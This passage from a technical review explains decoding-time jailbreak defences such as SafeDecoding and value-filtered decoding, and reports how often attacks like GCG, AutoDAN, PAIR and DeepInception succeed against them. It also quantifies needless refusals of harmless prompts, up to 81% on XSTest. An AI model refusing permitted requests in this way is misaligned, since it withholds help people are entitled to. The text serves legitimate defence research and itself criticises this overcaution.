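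The full method adds a second step, in which a separate model looks at the request, the image and a caption, and decides whether answering would be safe. For only about the first five tokens, SafeCoDe then raises the logits of words that begin refusals if the verdict is "unsafe", and lowers them if it is "safe". This again multiplies the probabilities of those words. Liu and colleagues tested the full method on four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and report that it gave the best balance between missed dangers and needless refusals on all four. The method needs a second run of the model, a caption and a verdict, and an error in the verdict would push the answer the wrong way.

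### Extrapolating an average

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, worked with raw probabilities instead of logits. Let p be the original model's probability for a token, and p′ the probability under a version fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The score of the token is

p + α(p′ − p) = (1 − α)p + αp′

For α between 0 and 1, this is an ordinary average. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which gives the original model a weight of −2 and the cautious one a weight of 3. SafeDecoding is therefore an extrapolated average, and it works as follows:

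1. Rank the tokens under each model, and extend both lists equally until they have at least five tokens in common.
2. Score only these shared tokens, and rescale the scores to sum to one.
3. Use the scores to choose the first two tokens of the answer.
4. Let the original model write the rest.

The first step protects against tokens to which only one model assigns high probability. Stopping after two tokens limits the extra computation, and relies on the observation that a model's opening words largely determine whether it complies. Some scores can be negative, but this doesn't matter if the method picks the highest-scoring token.

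Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the cautious version on refusals that the model itself had written to 36 harmful requests. Fine-tuning took less than a minute. They tested five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each against six kinds of jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a known refusal phrase. GPT-4 separately rated how harmful the answers were, and its ratings supported the same conclusion. Helpfulness is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary tasks such as writing, maths and coding.

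The table shows the success rates of four attacks on Vicuna-7B. The last row is calculated rather than measured. It is the mean of the first two rows, which is the expected result of choosing one of the two models at random for each request.

| Method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 |
| Cautious version alone | 8% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 3.46 |
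| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 |
| Random choice, calculated | 54% | 48% | 53% | 50% | 5.08 |

SafeDecoding resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR better than either of the models it combines. No average over the two models' whole answers could do this, because such an average amounts to picking one model at random to write each answer. To match SafeDecoding's helpfulness, it would have to pick the original model about 98% of the time, and would then be almost as easy to attack as that model. With SafeDecoding, generation took 7% longer for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama 2, which already resisted most of the attacks. Llama 2's helpfulness score fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

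The defence was weaker on Dolphin, an uncensored model. Direct harmful requests still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%, and the DeepInception attack succeeded every time with or without the defence. Xu and colleagues report that 31 of 250 answers began with a refusal and then complied. The defence cannot correct these answers because it changes only the first two tokens.

### How strong weights cause needless refusals

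Extrapolation can produce a refusal even when both models are more likely to comply. Suppose the original model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.90 and a refusing one 0.05, while the cautious version gives them 0.62 and 0.30. Any average of the two models would still give the compliant token the higher probability, but extrapolating with α = 3 gives it a score of 0.06 and the refusing token 0.80.

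At α = 3, the compliant token keeps the higher score only if its lead under the cautious version is more than two thirds of its lead under the original. Here the lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32, well below that limit. A little extra caution on harmless requests can therefore turn into outright refusals. Multiplying with the same weights, 3 and −2, does not help, because it favours the refusal by about 37 to 1. The strong weights cause the problem under both rules. The three-outcome example at the start showed the same effect for whole answers.

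A later test suggests that SafeDecoding often causes needless refusals. Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, tested it on three families of models, using lists of phrases to recognise refusals. On ToxicChat, where 4,717 of the 5,083 prompts are harmless, they report a needless refusal rate of 62.9% with SafeDecoding, compared with 15.5% when the models always chose the most likely next token. The rate of successful attacks fell from 32.3% to 7.4%.

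They also used XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to whittle a knife. Their detailed results imply that SafeDecoding increased needless refusals here, although the published rate falls from 57.6% to 45.1%. SafeDecoding refused all 200 harmful prompts, and only 49.6% of its refusals were correct, which implies about 203 needless refusals. That is 45% of all 450 prompts but 81% of the harmless ones. For the unmodified models, the same calculation gives 46% instead of the published 57.6%, and both figures are below 81%. On ToxicChat, the corrected rate for SafeDecoding is about 68%.

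These results are compatible with the small loss on MT-Bench. A cautious model is unlikely to refuse an ordinary maths or coding task, so such a benchmark can miss refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Chiniya and colleagues propose checking the prompt first and forcing a refusal only if the check flags it. This added 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. The method was far less disruptive than SafeDecoding but also less protective. On XSTest, it refused about 6% of harmless prompts, and 9% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under SafeDecoding. On ToxicChat, it refused fewer than 3% of harmless prompts, but 27.3% of attacks succeeded.

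A model can be made safer without refusing more often. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) describes the SafeInfer method, which also intervenes during generation. Successful attacks and needless refusals were both lowest when one of its settings was about 0.5.

### Filtering tokens by estimated safety

Another approach changes the base model's probabilities only when a token looks unsafe. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) define the *value* of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will be safe once the base model has completed it. Their filter excludes every next token that would bring this value below a threshold, by multiplying its probability by zero and the others by one, and then rescales the rest. Of all the distributions that give the excluded tokens zero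 probability, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

If V is exact, the filter can't make answers less safe on average. The value before a token is the mean of the values after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. Removing the tokens with the lowest values can't lower that mean.

The filter may also interrupt an answer that would have turned out to be safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this happens. Let s be the probability of a safe answer to a given prompt before the model has written anything. The proof has four steps:

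1. At each point in the answer, divide the current odds of an unsafe result by the odds at the start. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers, divided by its probability among safe ones.
2. Among safe answers, the average of this ratio is always one, and its expected next value is always its current value.
3. A non-negative quantity with these properties has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. This result is known as Ville's inequality.
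4. V falls below c only if the odds of an unsafe result exceed (1 − c)/c. Dividing by the starting odds, (1 − s)/s, gives the value of k.

The result is

P(needless intervention) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − s)/s]

If 90% of answers to a prompt are safe, the limit is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. For a set of prompts, the second factor becomes an average over the prompts that led to safe answers.

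In practice, V must be estimated. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the base model's internal activations, and its predictions were off by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The proof no longer applies when V is estimated, so they choose the threshold c from data. They generate answers to new prompts with the base model, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimate of V in each. They then set c so that no more than a chosen share of these answers would trigger the filter. This guarantee holds however poor the estimates are, but only if later prompts come from the same source as the prompts used to set c, which may not be true of an attacker's prompts.

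The experiments used three models from Mistral, Meta and Google, and three sets of safety-related prompts. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers, and agreed with human labels in 256 of 280 cases. It had also labelled the value network's training data, so the filter may have learned to satisfy this particular judge. The table gives results for one set of prompts, HH-RLHF, on which 84% of the unmodified model's answers were safe.

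| Permitted rate of needless interventions | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 45 |

When the filter was allowed to change at most 5% of the answers that were already safe, it did not measurably improve safety. To raise the share of safe answers to 93.5%, it had to be allowed to change almost half of the already safe ones. At the loosest setting, 68% of answers reached a point where the filter found none of the 40 tokens it tried acceptable and had to use the least bad one.

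A needless intervention is any change to a safe answer, a much broader category than refusals. The study did not directly measure refusals of harmless requests. Its helpfulness judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so some of the decline in the third column is desirable. The filter could also make an answer worse. In one published example, the base model declined to explain how to make a weapon, but the filtered version began to explain it.

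### Filtering compared with tilting

Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with three other methods that used the same value estimates and chose from up to 40 candidates for each token. Controlled decoding multiplies a token's probability by e^(λV), an exponential tilt applied one token at a time. CARDS is designed to produce the same kind of tilt by accepting or rejecting candidates at random. ARGS adds a multiple of V to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

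The filter kept answers much closer in meaning to the base model's at the same level of safety. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better, but had no advantage on one of the three prompt sets. The other methods lowered safety and helpfulness on answers that were already safe. All the methods ran at similar speeds, except that the filter and CARDS became somewhat slower at strong settings.

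The filter's advantage in similarity may come partly from how the methods use random numbers. The filter draws a token as usual and keeps it if it passes, so it can reproduce the base model's answer exactly. Controlled decoding draws many candidates and chooses among them, which can produce a different text even if the probabilities have hardly changed.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random errors to the value estimates. The filter gave more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. Without added errors, the filter's rates of safe answers on the three sets of prompts were 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%, compared with 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% for controlled decoding.

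The comparison was uneven because the tilt used λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. At that strength, the tilt raises the odds of a certainly safe token over a certainly unsafe one by only 22%, although small changes can build up over an answer. The paper's theory also implies that such a weak tilt is very resistant to errors. If every estimate is wrong by up to 0.1, the tilted probabilities can shift by at most 1% in total at λ = 0.2, but by up to 46% at λ = 10. For the filter, the worst case depends on how many tokens have values near the threshold. The test therefore shows that a fairly strong filter remained safer than a weak tilt, but not which is more robust at equal strength.

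### What a test of the rule alone would require

This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the combination rule, since the base model and the safety estimates stayed the same. But both methods combine a policy with a safety estimate, which ARGS does by adding and controlled decoding by multiplying, so the comparison doesn't test averaging two policies against multiplying them. The methods also select tokens differently, because ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token while controlled decoding samples.

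The other studies can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways, any of which could explain a lower harm rate in one of them. DExperts uses two helper models trained on similar text, whereas the CARE pilot subtracts a single uncensored model. DExperts discards implausible tokens before combining the models, CARE does so afterwards, and SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that both of its models rank highly. SafeDecoding changes two tokens per answer, while DExperts and the CARE pilot change all of them. The weights sum to one in DExperts and SafeDecoding but not in CARE. Each study also uses its own prompts and judge.

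A simple way to run the missing test is to replace (1 − α)p + αp′ in SafeDecoding with p^(1−α) × p′^α, keeping its two models, shared tokens and two-step limit. The two rules would sometimes disagree. Suppose the original model gives a complying first token probability 0.90 and a refusing one 0.05, and the cautious version gives them 0.75 and 0.12. At α = 3, the extrapolated average ranks the complying token higher, while the extrapolated product ranks the refusing token higher. Running both versions on harmful and harmless requests would show how often they disagree and which rule handles those cases better.
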